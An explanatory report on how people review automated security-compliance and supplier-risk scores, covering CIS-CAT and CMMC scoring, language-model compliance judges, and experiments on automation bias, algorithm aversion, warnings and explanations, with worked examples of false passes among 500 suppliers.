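# Human review of automated scores in security compliance and procurement

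## What the scores measure and what human review means

Companies and public bodies buy much of their software, data storage and technical support from outside suppliers, and a weakness at a supplier can expose the buyer's data. Buyers therefore ask for proof of security before they sign, such as a completed questionnaire, a certificate or an auditor's report. Reading these by hand is slow, and a large buyer may deal with hundreds of suppliers. Software now does part of the work and returns a score, which may be a number, a letter, a colour or a pass/fail verdict. The score indicates how secure a system is, whether it meets a standard, or how risky a supplier looks.

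Most of these scores are advisory, and a person makes the decision. Human review means that a person with the competence, time and authority to reject the score examines it and the evidence behind it before it takes effect. Review guards against false passes, where the tool rates a deficient supplier or control as sound, and false fails, where it rates a sound one as deficient. A control is a single security measure, such as a password rule.

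### Four ways to make a score

A configuration check compares a computer's settings with a list of recommended ones. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, publishes such lists, called benchmarks, each with hundreds of recommendations for one product. Its tool, CIS-CAT Pro, collects a machine's settings, tests them and marks each recommendation as a pass or a fail. The total score is the number of passes divided by the number of recommendations that could result in a pass or a fail, times 100 (CIS, 2021).

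The tool marks some recommendations "Manual" instead of pass or fail, either because no script can audit them reliably or because nobody has written the automated test yet. CIS states on a support page that these recommendations do not affect the percentage. Suppose a benchmark has 200 recommendations, 150 automated and 50 manual, and a server passes 135 of the automated ones. Its score is 90% whether the administrator has carried out all 50 manual recommendations or none, so the share of the whole list in place could be anything from 67.5% to 92.5%.

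CIS calls the manual items "equally important" and warns that people who look only at the automated results may be leaving security gaps. For the Microsoft 365 benchmark, added to the tool in February 2026, CIS still promises pass or fail results for the recommendations flagged as automated. A person can also change the total. If an organisation has already dealt with the risk behind a "Fail" by some other means, CIS lets it record an exception that turns the result into a "Pass". A buyer who receives only the percentage cannot tell how many passes came from exceptions.

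A weighted total multiplies each measurement by a number representing its importance, then adds the results. Paul and Alsmadi (2026), in *A Unified Compliance Aggregator Framework for Automated Multi-Tool Security Assessment*, built one for Linux servers. They converted six scans to a common scale of 0 to 100 and weighted the two broadest at 20% each and the other four at 15% each. One server with default settings scored 59, 67.4 and 57.8 on the three scans that measure compliance, a difference of almost ten points depending on the scan.

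Their comparison of two web servers is more troubling. An ordinary server with default settings scored 49.36, while a server running DVWA, a web application built with security holes for teaching, scored 70.55. None of the six scans tests the application itself, so the holes did not lower the server's score. More than half of the 21-point gap came from the network scan, on which the ordinary server scored 0 and the DVWA server 81. Paul and Alsmadi concede that their weights are subjective, and they ran each scan only once, so the exact figures may not repeat. Changing the weights would not make the total account for the holes in the application.

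The marks in a weighted score can come from people rather than software. The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive government information, has a scale of 110 points. According to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, contractors lose one, three or five points for each control they have not put in place. People judge the controls, and the score is then calculated from their judgements without rechecking them.

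A statistical risk estimate is a probability. ConnectSecure, a security software vendor, describes a model that estimates each day how likely attackers are to exploit each published software flaw within the next 30 days. An estimate of 5% means that attackers should exploit about 50 of every 1,000 flaws with that estimate, so no single case can prove it wrong. The estimate for a flaw is the same for every company that runs the software, regardless of how well the company has protected it.

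Some supplier scores combine suppliers' own answers with estimates. ProcessUnity, which sells supplier-risk software, calculates a weighted average of control scores, each based on an answer that either the supplier attested or an algorithm predicted. A reviewer who sees only the average cannot tell how much of it is based on predictions.

The newest kind of score is a judgement by a language model (LLM), an AI system that reads and writes text. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight small models on companies' written security policies. Its software splits a policy into overlapping passages and gives the model the ones most relevant to one control in ISO 27002, an international catalogue of 93 security controls. The model judges whether the policy covers the control and writes a justification. It is not given the text of the standard, so it relies on what it learned about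 ISO 27002 in training.

Negi and colleagues limit the verdict to whether the documents cover a requirement. If a policy promises that departing employees lose their access the same day, the correct verdict is conformity even if their accounts actually stay open for months. The written justification makes this easy to forget because it reads like the reasoning of someone who has inspected the company.

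### When advice becomes the decision

A score stops being advisory when it is tied to a threshold, a value at which something happens automatically, such as exclusion from a tender. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), certain contractors must reach a particular CMMC level as a condition of contract award. Snodgrass (2025), in *CMMC Update*, quotes the rule that a contractor can hold a conditional status at the second level only if its score divided by the number of requirements is at least 0.8, or 88 of 110. Other conditions also apply, but a contractor with 87 points does not qualify even if an official considers the difference trivial.

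A score can also decide the outcome without any rule, if the people who receive it never depart from it. The British Post Office scandal is an extreme case. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recount how a faulty accounting system that involved no AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The system's users trusted its output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

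A product description that calls a score "advisory" is therefore weak evidence that people make the decision, and laws on automated decisions have their own tests for whether a decision is automated. It is more useful to know how often staff depart from the score and what reasons they give. Staff may rarely depart from it because it is accurate or because they barely check it, and finding out which requires reading some of the files.

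### Where a person can step in

Human review can begin before anyone uses the tool on a real supplier. The buyer can run it on systems whose condition is already known, find out what it does not test, and decide whether the weights and the threshold suit the purchase. Such a trial can reveal problems like the DVWA server's result. It cannot reveal that a particular supplier's data was out of date, because it examines only the tool.

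A person who reviews one supplier's score at the time of the decision can still stop it from taking effect, so this is human review in the strict sense. It is also the most expensive kind, so buyers are tempted to review only bad scores. Sampling afterwards costs less. A reviewer picks finished cases at random and works through them again. The supplier may already hold the contract by then, so sampling mostly improves later decisions, when the buyer changes a threshold or repairs the tool.

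Suppliers bear the expense of appealing, and they have every reason to appeal a false fail that lost them a contract but no reason to report a false pass that won them one. They may not even know about the false pass. A buyer that measures its tool's accuracy by counting successful appeals will therefore learn nothing about false passes, which are the errors that expose its data.

At any of these points the reviewer needs evidence beyond the score. For some complex Microsoft 365 recommendations, CIS has the tool export the underlying data, such as a list of user accounts, and it also offers an export of the full configuration for manual review. Evidence also shows when there is no finding. CIS explains that a result of "Unknown" in CIS-CAT Pro means the tool failed to connect to the machine or to run its commands there. An inexperienced reader could mistake this for a minor defect in the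 machine.

A competent reviewer understands both the security question and the tool's limits. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of the systems they work with. Reviewers also need time, because disagreeing with a score takes more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes a randomised experiment in which participants were less likely to correct erroneous AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Finally, reviewers need the authority to reject a score without a superior's permission, and they should not have to explain every rejection if colleagues who accept scores explain nothing. Reviewers should record their reasons whether they accept or reject the score. If the file contains only "score accepted", a later auditor or a supplier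 on appeal cannot tell whether anyone looked at the evidence.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even a well-equipped reviewer may defer to the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite available evidence against it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026)

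Mosier and colleagues are credited with naming automation bias and dividing it into two errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when an analyst sees a clean scan and never opens the expired certificate in the same folder. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect output. For example, an analyst might exclude a bidder over a red rating even though test results in the file refute it. An explicit "pass" on a deficient supplier can produce both errors at once, since whoever approves the supplier follows a wrong verdict and overlooks an unflagged problem.

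Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from a machine. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes people who distrust an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them, and then ignore its correct predictions. In a procurement office, an analyst might dismiss a justified red flag because "the scanner always complains". Sometimes the scanner does flag too much, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid.

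Employers influence whether their staff favour the automated system or human judgement. Kahn and colleagues compare two US missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, and find that the Army's practice favoured the system while the Navy's favoured the human. Both organisations had accidents. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical could therefore replace one kind of error with another. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too heavily on AI. A buyer could run one by placing a few files with known wrong scores among the real ones. These would have to include both wrong fails and wrong passes to detect both tendencies.

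### A worked example with 500 suppliers

All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic. A buyer has 500 suppliers, 50 of which are deficient. Its tool flags 80% of the deficient suppliers and clears 90% of the sound ones.

| | Deficient | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the supplier | 40 | 45 (false fails) | 85 |
| Tool passes the supplier | 10 (false passes) | 405 | 415 |
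| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

Suppose the buyer reviews every flag and nothing else, and its reviewers never make a mistake. They confirm the 40 deficient suppliers and clear the 45 sound ones. All ten false passes remain, because nobody opens those files. Better training or more time per flag would not help. The buyer's procedure causes this error of omission, which would occur even if no reviewer had any automation bias.

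The table also implies that careful reviewers should overturn about 45 of the 85 flags, or 53%. If they overturn none, they are probably confirming whatever the tool reports. The expected rate depends heavily on how many suppliers are deficient. If only 10 of the 500 were deficient, the same tool would raise 57 flags, 8 of them correct, and careful reviewers would overturn 86%.

More than half of such a tool's flags are wrong, so daily use encourages reviewers to distrust its flags. Its passes are right almost 98% of the time, which encourages reviewers to stop checking them, including the ten false passes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

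Finding the ten false passes requires reviewing suppliers that the tool passed. At an assumed two hours per file, reviewing the 85 flagged suppliers takes 170 hours and reviewing all 500 takes 1,000. Reviewing a random sample of 50 passes as well as the flags adds 100 hours. On average, reviewers would find 1.2 of the ten false passes in that sample, and about one time in four they would find none. Several rounds of sampling would give a rough estimate of how often the tool misses a deficient supplier, but most of the deficient suppliers would remain approved. A buyer that cannot tolerate even one deficient supplier in a sensitive role has to review each supplier that passed for that role.

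## Experiments on how people use automated security advice

The reviewers in the 500-supplier example never made a mistake, but real reviewers do, and an automated score can make their mistakes more or less likely. Researchers have studied this with security students and analysts, mostly using threat reports and security alerts. An alert is a warning of suspicious activity on a network, and an analyst often has seconds or minutes to decide whether the threat is real. A supplier file is longer, and its reviewer may not learn for years whether the decision was right.

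The participants in these experiments were students, military cadets, members of the public and security analysts. None of the experiments tested staff who approve suppliers or check compliance for a living, so applying the results to a procurement office takes some guesswork.

### Advice with an AI label

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people judge advice differently when they believe it comes from a machine. The researchers asked 57 master's students to analyse eight threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, and attributed the final recommendation in each report to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. The students tended to disagree with the recommendation when it carried the AI label. Those with more security expertise tended to agree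 with it, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

This looks like algorithm aversion, but a disagreement rate doesn't measure how often students were wrong to disagree. A student who rejects a bad recommendation because it came from an AI is right, though for a poor reason, and the rate counts that student together with one who rejects a good recommendation.

Van Gerwen and colleagues also asked the students how biased the recommendations seemed. An equivalence test showed that the difference in perceived bias between the two labels was small enough to ignore. Perceived bias depended instead on whether the students disagreed with the recommendation, whoever had supposedly made it. If procurement analysts behave the same way, their complaints that a tool is biased may only show that they disagree with its scores.

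The researchers relate their findings to entry-level analysts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. They add that experiments with experienced professionals are needed before anyone applies the results to professional practice.

### Better answers that are more alike

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked through six security tasks without help, while ten others did the same tasks with any language model they liked.

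Students with language models did better on routine tasks than those without. The largest difference was on a harmless email that they had to distinguish from phishing, which is fraud that tricks people into giving away passwords or other data. Only 18% of the unaided students recognised the email as harmless, compared with 88% of those with a model. These figures should be treated with caution because the paper also gives the unaided group's lowest score on the phishing questions as 64%, which conflicts with the 18%.

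The students with models also gave answers that were more alike. They ranked six passwords in more similar orders and rated four security policies more uniformly. When asked how to prevent phishing, 70% of them mentioned training, compared with 27% of the unaided students.

The advantage was less clear on the hardest tasks. Students with a model often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against attacks it does little to stop. Several also chose the wrong defence when the correct answer was to share threat information with other organisations.

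Pekaric and colleagues conclude that language models can increase automation bias, especially among people who score low on a questionnaire about recovering from stress. Their design cannot establish this, because a test of automation bias needs advice that the researchers know to be wrong, and they did not plant any. The students could use any model, so they may have received different advice. A student who misapplied redundancy may have copied the model or made the mistake alone.

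Similar answers do not prove automation bias either, because people who all know the right answer also agree. The groups also differed in age, with the unaided students averaging 31 and the others 27. With about ten people in each group, two individuals can move a percentage by 20 points. Pekaric and colleagues call the work exploratory and did not set out to generalise from it.

If two reviewers consult the same model before judging a supplier, they may agree because of the model. Their agreement then gives a buyer that relies on a second opinion weaker evidence than it appears to.

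### How trust develops with use

A reviewer may see hundreds of scores from one tool, and the first few may influence how they treat the rest. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) observed people sorting a series of simulated alerts with the help of an AI tool designed to mislead them on some alerts. The researchers recorded each decision and how long it took, and periodically asked participants to explain their reasoning.

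Participants who received correct recommendations early on often began accepting them almost automatically, and decided faster. Those who received misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants, including some who had already expressed doubts about the tool, also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones.

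This is weak evidence. The description of the participants doesn't include how many there were, and it states that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, everyone saw the misleading recommendations at the same point, and the two groups differed in how they reacted to them. A buyer could test the idea properly by giving new reviewers the same practice files, with the tool's errors near the beginning for some and near the end for others.

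Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. The interviewees assessed five risks of these models, including invented facts and leaked data. In almost all the interviews, they gave over-reliance the highest rating.

A few interviewees admitted that they do not always check a model's output. One manager said this habit could form when people use a language model in their daily lives, find that it works and begin to trust it at work. They might skip one review because that is easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions without anyone noticing. Others blamed time pressure, exhaustion, inexperience and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong.

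Earlier research found that these teams complained most about false alarms. The interviewees now worried more about real attacks that a trusted model fails to flag. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." In supplier review, the equivalent would be worrying less about false fails and more about false passes.

Interviews cannot show how often any of this happens. Thurner and colleagues also chose the five risks and defined over-reliance for the interviewees, and they acknowledge that this may have made over-reliance seem more important. The interviewees' admissions that they left output unchecked are more convincing than their ratings, because people have little reason to invent a lapse in their own work. Some interviewees may not have admitted their lapses.

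### Evidence from other fields

*What is Human in Judgment?* cites work from the 1990s by Mosier and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to use an automated aid as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. The article's own experiment, run in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, included the kind of wrong advice that was missing from Pekaric and colleagues' study. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom had attended university and were 25 or younger.

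Each participant saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The participant then received randomly right or wrong advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change the answer. In the easier trials, all the features needed to identify the aircraft were visible. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of these trials, and cadets did so in 3.9%.

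These percentages understate the problem because they are shares of all the trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* also gives statistical estimates of how often people followed the advice when it was wrong, which were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

The article also reports that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer, and participants who kept their answer in those rounds did not reject the advice. The researchers state that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis contains 1,592 rounds, and the 702 participants had only about 1,580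 easier rounds with AI advice in total (five easier rounds each, 45% of them with advice).

Rejecting correct automated output can be disastrous. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets may have done better because they learn about AI at West Point, but they were also better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, the cadets differed from the public in their military training and their reasons for taking part, so the experiment cannot show that teaching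 people about AI protects them.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. So if a buyer gives its reviewers the results of a trial of the tool, competent reviewers may take those results into account.

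The experiment could not measure errors of omission, such as missing the ten false passes in the 500-supplier example, so the cadets' low figures give a buyer no reason to think such errors are rare.

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked for reasons why some studies find automation bias and others do not. Five of the studies that found it recruited online crowd workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others gave experts tasks that were not part of their work. Three tested experts on familiar tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

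Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies with automation bias but sort ten into groups, so their tally is imprecise. The studies they compare also used different tools and tasks. Applying a figure from crowd workers directly to experienced auditors would be a mistake.

It is less clear what protects the experts. They may know enough to recognise wrong advice, or they may care more about the result. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias in the other studies. If they are right, expertise alone will not protect a buyer. A qualified analyst may be on the 300th supplier file of the year and not expect to learn whether any of the decisions were correct. That analyst may have little more incentive to be careful than a crowd worker.

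The kind of score probably matters too. Most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something, which is harder than checking a present fact. A reviewer can log in to a server and see whether a password rule is in place, but cannot verify a 5% chance that attackers will exploit a flaw next month. Ziadeh and Knoche also warn that tired users may read only what a tool has highlighted. This is a risk with tools that select passages from a supplier's policies, because a commitment that seems to be missing may be in a passage the tool left out.

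### Remedies

One simple remedy is to have the reviewer read the evidence and record a verdict before seeing the score. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming an opinion. Forming an opinion first can lead to more appropriate use of the tool and more accurate decisions. The studies they cite for this used experts in their own domain, so it is one of the more relevant findings for professional reviewers.

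A reviewer who must reach a verdict before seeing the automated score has to do the whole assessment, so the tool saves little time. Reviewers may also cling to a first answer that is wrong. In the West Point experiment, few people changed their answers after seeing the advice, but everyone answered first, so the experiment cannot show whether that order helped. A buyer could send any case where the reviewer's verdict and the score disagree to a second person who has seen neither.

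Warnings are even easier to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested them in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue and decided from the proportion of dark and light cells whether a patient was ill. An AI gave an answer beside each picture. It was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on pictures with the same mix of colours. A supplier tool can also fail consistently on one kind of case, like the scans in the previous section that could not detect holes in a web application.

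In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figures. On the pictures that the AI got wrong, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time, respectively. The clear difference was between the first and third groups, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute recommend emphasising the risk of error more than the accuracy.

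A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced errors. In the second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the affected pictures, compared with about 30% for those who did not. In the third experiment, people who used the AI after a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

That last result partly reflects the task, which participants could do well on their own, so the AI could add little except errors, whereas a supplier tool may detect things that a reviewer would never find unaided. The result still shows that a sentence on the screen cannot make a faulty tool harmless.

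Reviewers who know how often a tool is wrong may still be unable to tell which of its scores are wrong. In the first experiment, the students who received no figures estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the real 17%, but they had followed more of its wrong advice than the other students.

Participants also kept making the AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. In the second experiment, Vicente and Matute disconnected the AI and had participants classify more pictures alone. Those who had received no warning misclassified about 28% of the pictures with the mix that the AI used to get wrong, but about 4% of those with the reverse mix, which should be equally easy to judge. Those who had read the warning misclassified about 14% of the pictures with the mix that the AI used to get wrong. The participants seem to have learned the AI's mistake as though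 it were part of the task.

Explanations are the easiest remedy for software vendors to build in, and the evidence for them is mixed. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students 16 alerts each, with recommendations from an AI tool. Every participant worked with four styles of explanation: a display of the tool's confidence, a short written justification, a counterfactual, and a hybrid that showed the confidence first and a justification on request. A counterfactual states what would have changed the recommendation. For example, an alert might have received lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats.

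| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written justification | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The written justification was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. The counterfactual led to better decisions and required the most mental effort. The difference between the counterfactual and the hybrid was not statistically significant.

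These results can help a designer choose between the four explanation styles, but they cannot show whether explanations reduce automation bias, because no participant worked without one. Rajhans also does not report accuracy separately for alerts on which the AI was wrong. A style that persuades people to accept everything would score well overall if the AI was usually right. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes the design recommendations as preliminary because the study was small.

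Broader reviews have found less benefit from explanations. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Some security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had similar doubts about explanations because a language model can give sound reasons for a wrong answer.

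Romeo and Conti place more hope in getting people to verify the output themselves. This seems to conflict with the experiment in the previous section, in which people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took extra effort. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier research which found that people trust a tool too much when its output is hard to verify. The two findings are compatible if checking is compulsory but easy. A buyer can require the reviewer to open the test results and record what they show, and can put those results one click away from the score.

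Accountability has the least support in this evidence. Interviewees told Thurner and colleagues that analysts feel less personally responsible when they share a decision with an AI. Rajhans recommends keeping a record of which explanations an analyst opened before acting. Neither study tested whether people decide better when they know they will have to answer for the result. Naming a responsible reviewer is still sensible, because a supplier or an auditor then knows whom to ask. But a reviewer who fears blame may follow the score more closely, since a mistake is easier to defend if the tool made it too.

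### The 500 suppliers with imperfect reviewers

None of these studies measured how many deficient suppliers a reviewer catches, so the figures here are assumptions, like those in the first part of the example. The tool has passed 415 suppliers, 10 of which are deficient, and the buyer has 166 hours to look for those 10.

It could spread the time over all 415 files and leave the tool's "pass" visible. Or it could pick 83 of the files at random, hide the score and spend two hours on each, the time assumed earlier for a full review. Suppose the hurried reviewers, who see the passes, catch 30% of the deficient suppliers whose files they review, while the reviewers who can't see the score catch 80%. Suppose also that neither group fails a sound supplier.

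| | All 415 passes, score visible | Random 83 passes, score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Time per file | 24 minutes | 2 hours |
| Deficient suppliers among the files | 10 | 2 on average |
| Share that reviewers catch | 30% | 80% |
| Deficient suppliers found | 3 | 1.6 on average |
| Deficient suppliers still approved | 7 | 8.4 on average |

The quick review finds almost twice as many deficient suppliers in the same number of hours. However, the buyer does not know that there are ten deficient suppliers, so if its reviewers find three, it cannot tell whether they missed seven or none.

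The blind recheck finds fewer deficient suppliers, but the buyer can use it to estimate the total. Reviewers find an average of 1.6 deficient suppliers in 83 files, or 1.9%. They catch only 80% of the deficient suppliers in those files, so the buyer divides by 0.8 and gets 2.4%, which is the true share of false passes among all passes (10 in 415).

A single recheck gives only a rough estimate of the number of false passes. Reviewers would find 1.6 on average, but the count varies from one recheck to another. If they find one, the estimate for all 415 passes is about 6, and if they find two, it is 12 or 13. About one time in six they find none, and a careless buyer could conclude that the tool makes no such errors. Five rechecks of different files would cover all the passes and find eight of the ten false passes on average, but they would take 830 hours.

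The estimate also depends on the assumed 80% catch rate. If the reviewers catch only half of the deficient suppliers, they will find one on average, and the buyer will estimate 6 false passes when there are 10. The buyer can measure the catch rate by adding files with known deficiencies to the sample. The same correction would work for the quick review, but there the catch rate depends on how much the reviewers trust the tool, which can change from month to month.

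Hiding the score means hiding everything that reveals it, including colours, highlighted passages and colleagues' comments. Even then, reviewers who have used the tool for years may have learned to make the same mistakes it does, as Vicente and Matute's participants did, so people who do not normally use it are a better choice for the recheck.

Many of the security staff interviewed by Thurner and colleagues would prefer a tool that errs towards false alarms and leaves the final check to people. Suppose the buyer makes its tool stricter, so that it flags 90% of the deficient suppliers instead of 80% but clears only 80% of the sound ones instead of 90%. False passes fall from 10 to 5. Flags rise from 85 to 135, which adds 100 hours of review, and two-thirds of the flags are now wrong. If reviewers confirm every correct flag, they will find 45 deficient suppliers, five more than before. But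 if the false alarms make them more likely to dismiss flags, and they wrongly dismiss one in nine of the correct ones, they will find only 40, the same number as with the original tool.

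## Language models as security auditors

Rechecking all 415 passes in the 500-supplier example would take reviewers 830 hours. A language model can read the same files much faster, so a buyer may want to use one as the auditor, or as a second reviewer of another tool's scores. Whether either use is safe depends on how often the model's verdicts are right and which kinds of errors it makes.

### From requirement to verdict

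Suppose the control is data masking, which means hiding sensitive details, such as most digits of a card number, from people who don't need them. The first step is to select passages from the policy as evidence. In the ReCon benchmark, Negi and colleagues gave the model five passages of up to 250 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), so it read about two pages at most, however long the policy was.

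The prompt also contained the requirement, an instruction to act as an auditor, and the answer format. The model returned "conformity" or "non-conformity" with a justification.

Errors can come from how passages are selected for the model. The best model's agreement with human auditors ranged from 75.6% to 80.6% when only the selection method changed. The model can also misread what it receives. Gemma 3n, a small Google model, mistook the wording of a requirement in its prompt for part of the policy, and wrongly reported that the policy mentioned data masking. A reviewer would catch this only by checking the policy itself.

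Some models also gave a confidence score, but in the examples Negi and colleagues examined, the score only followed the verdict, at 30 for non-conformity and 90 or 95 for conformity. If a buyer sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer, the reviewer would see the failures but none of the passes.

### Accuracy against auditors' verdicts

ReCon used policy documents from three real organisations and treated the verdicts of certified auditors as correct. The auditors assessed 93 controls for each organisation, 279 in total, and found that the policies covered 169 and failed to cover 110. The language models were versions of Llama, Mistral, Phi, Gemma and Granite that can run on an ordinary office computer.

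Plain accuracy is misleading here because a model that answered "conformity" every time would be right on 169 of 279 controls, or 61%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of covered controls that the model marks as covered and the share of missing controls that it marks as missing. Always answering "conformity" scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. Mistral agreed with the auditors on 65.6% of controls, but its balanced accuracy was only 54.6%.

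The best model was the larger version of IBM's Granite 4.1, with a balanced accuracy of 75%. That figure does not show which kind of error was more common. Negi and colleagues also report two other measures for this model, a kappa of 0.528 and a correlation of 0.548. If all three measures cover the three organisations together, they imply roughly these counts:

| | Auditors: covered | Auditors: missing |
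|---|---|---|
| Model: conformity | 156 | 47 (false passes) |
| Model: non-conformity | 13 (false fails) | 63 |
| Total | 169 | 110 |

The model missed 43% of the real gaps but wrongly failed 8% of the covered controls. About 23% of its passes were wrong, compared with 17% of its failures. As in the 500-supplier example, reviewing only the failures would catch none of the 47 false passes.

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement), so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, the auditors passed 61% of the controls and the model passed 73%. If they had decided independently, they would have agreed on 0.61 × 0.73 + 0.39 × 0.27, or about 55% of the controls. They actually agreed on about 79%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.53.

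### When models disagree with each other

A buyer without an auditor's verdicts might ask several models and trust the answers on which they agree. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2026) provides some evidence on this approach. GitHub Actions is a service that automatically builds and tests software, following instructions in a file called a workflow. A carelessly written workflow can leak passwords or let an attacker change the software. Abrokwah and Ghaleb turned GitHub's documentation into a checklist of 30 criteria, and four open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Mistral and Phi-4) applied it to 95 workflows.

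All four models gave the same answer on 27% of the 2,850 items, and three of the four agreed on another 39%. They split more evenly on the remaining 35%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.28.

Agreement was highest on items about the workflow as a whole (74%) and lowest on permissions (33%). The permissions figure comes from a single criterion, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern. Still, permissions are plausibly hard to judge, because whether one is excessive depends on what the workflow needs to do, and the file doesn't always show that. Many other disagreements arose because models applied irrelevant rules. Some flagged workflows for not validating user inputs when the workflows took no inputs.

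Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for accuracy. Gemma 3 had the highest agreement rate in the study, 90%, but it was right on only 25% of the 295 items that the researchers checked by hand. Phi-4 did best with 49%, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, got 48%. Each item had three possible answers (yes, no and not applicable). These items came from cases where the models disagreed, so accuracy on the whole checklist was probably higher.

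Abrokwah and Ghaleb used GPT-5 to settle disputes. It sided with the majority in 564 of the 988 split cases, which left 424 for people. They report that this reduced manual checking by 81% and that GPT-5 matched expert judgement in 87% of the cases they checked. The 87% comes from only 79 cases and is hard to reconcile with the 48% accuracy. The 81% reduction comes from checking those 79 cases instead of all 424. The researchers left the other 345 out of their analysis, which a buyer could not do with unresolved questions about its suppliers.

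### Adding fixed checks

Another approach uses the model only for the parts of an audit that require reading and leaves the rest to ordinary software, which always returns the same output for the same input. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) presents such a system for IT-Grundschutz, the German government's method for securing an organisation's computers and data. Muth and Margraf tested it on RecPlast, a fictitious manufacturer for which the German security agency has published a complete set of documents and answers.

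One fixed check covered dependencies between systems. For example, if the model reported that an application stored its data on a central file server, software accepted the link only if the server appeared in the company's records. This check removed links to servers that didn't exist, but it could not show whether the application used the server. The models still produced plausible but false links. Claude 4.5 Haiku found 70% of the true dependencies, but more than half of the links it proposed were wrong.

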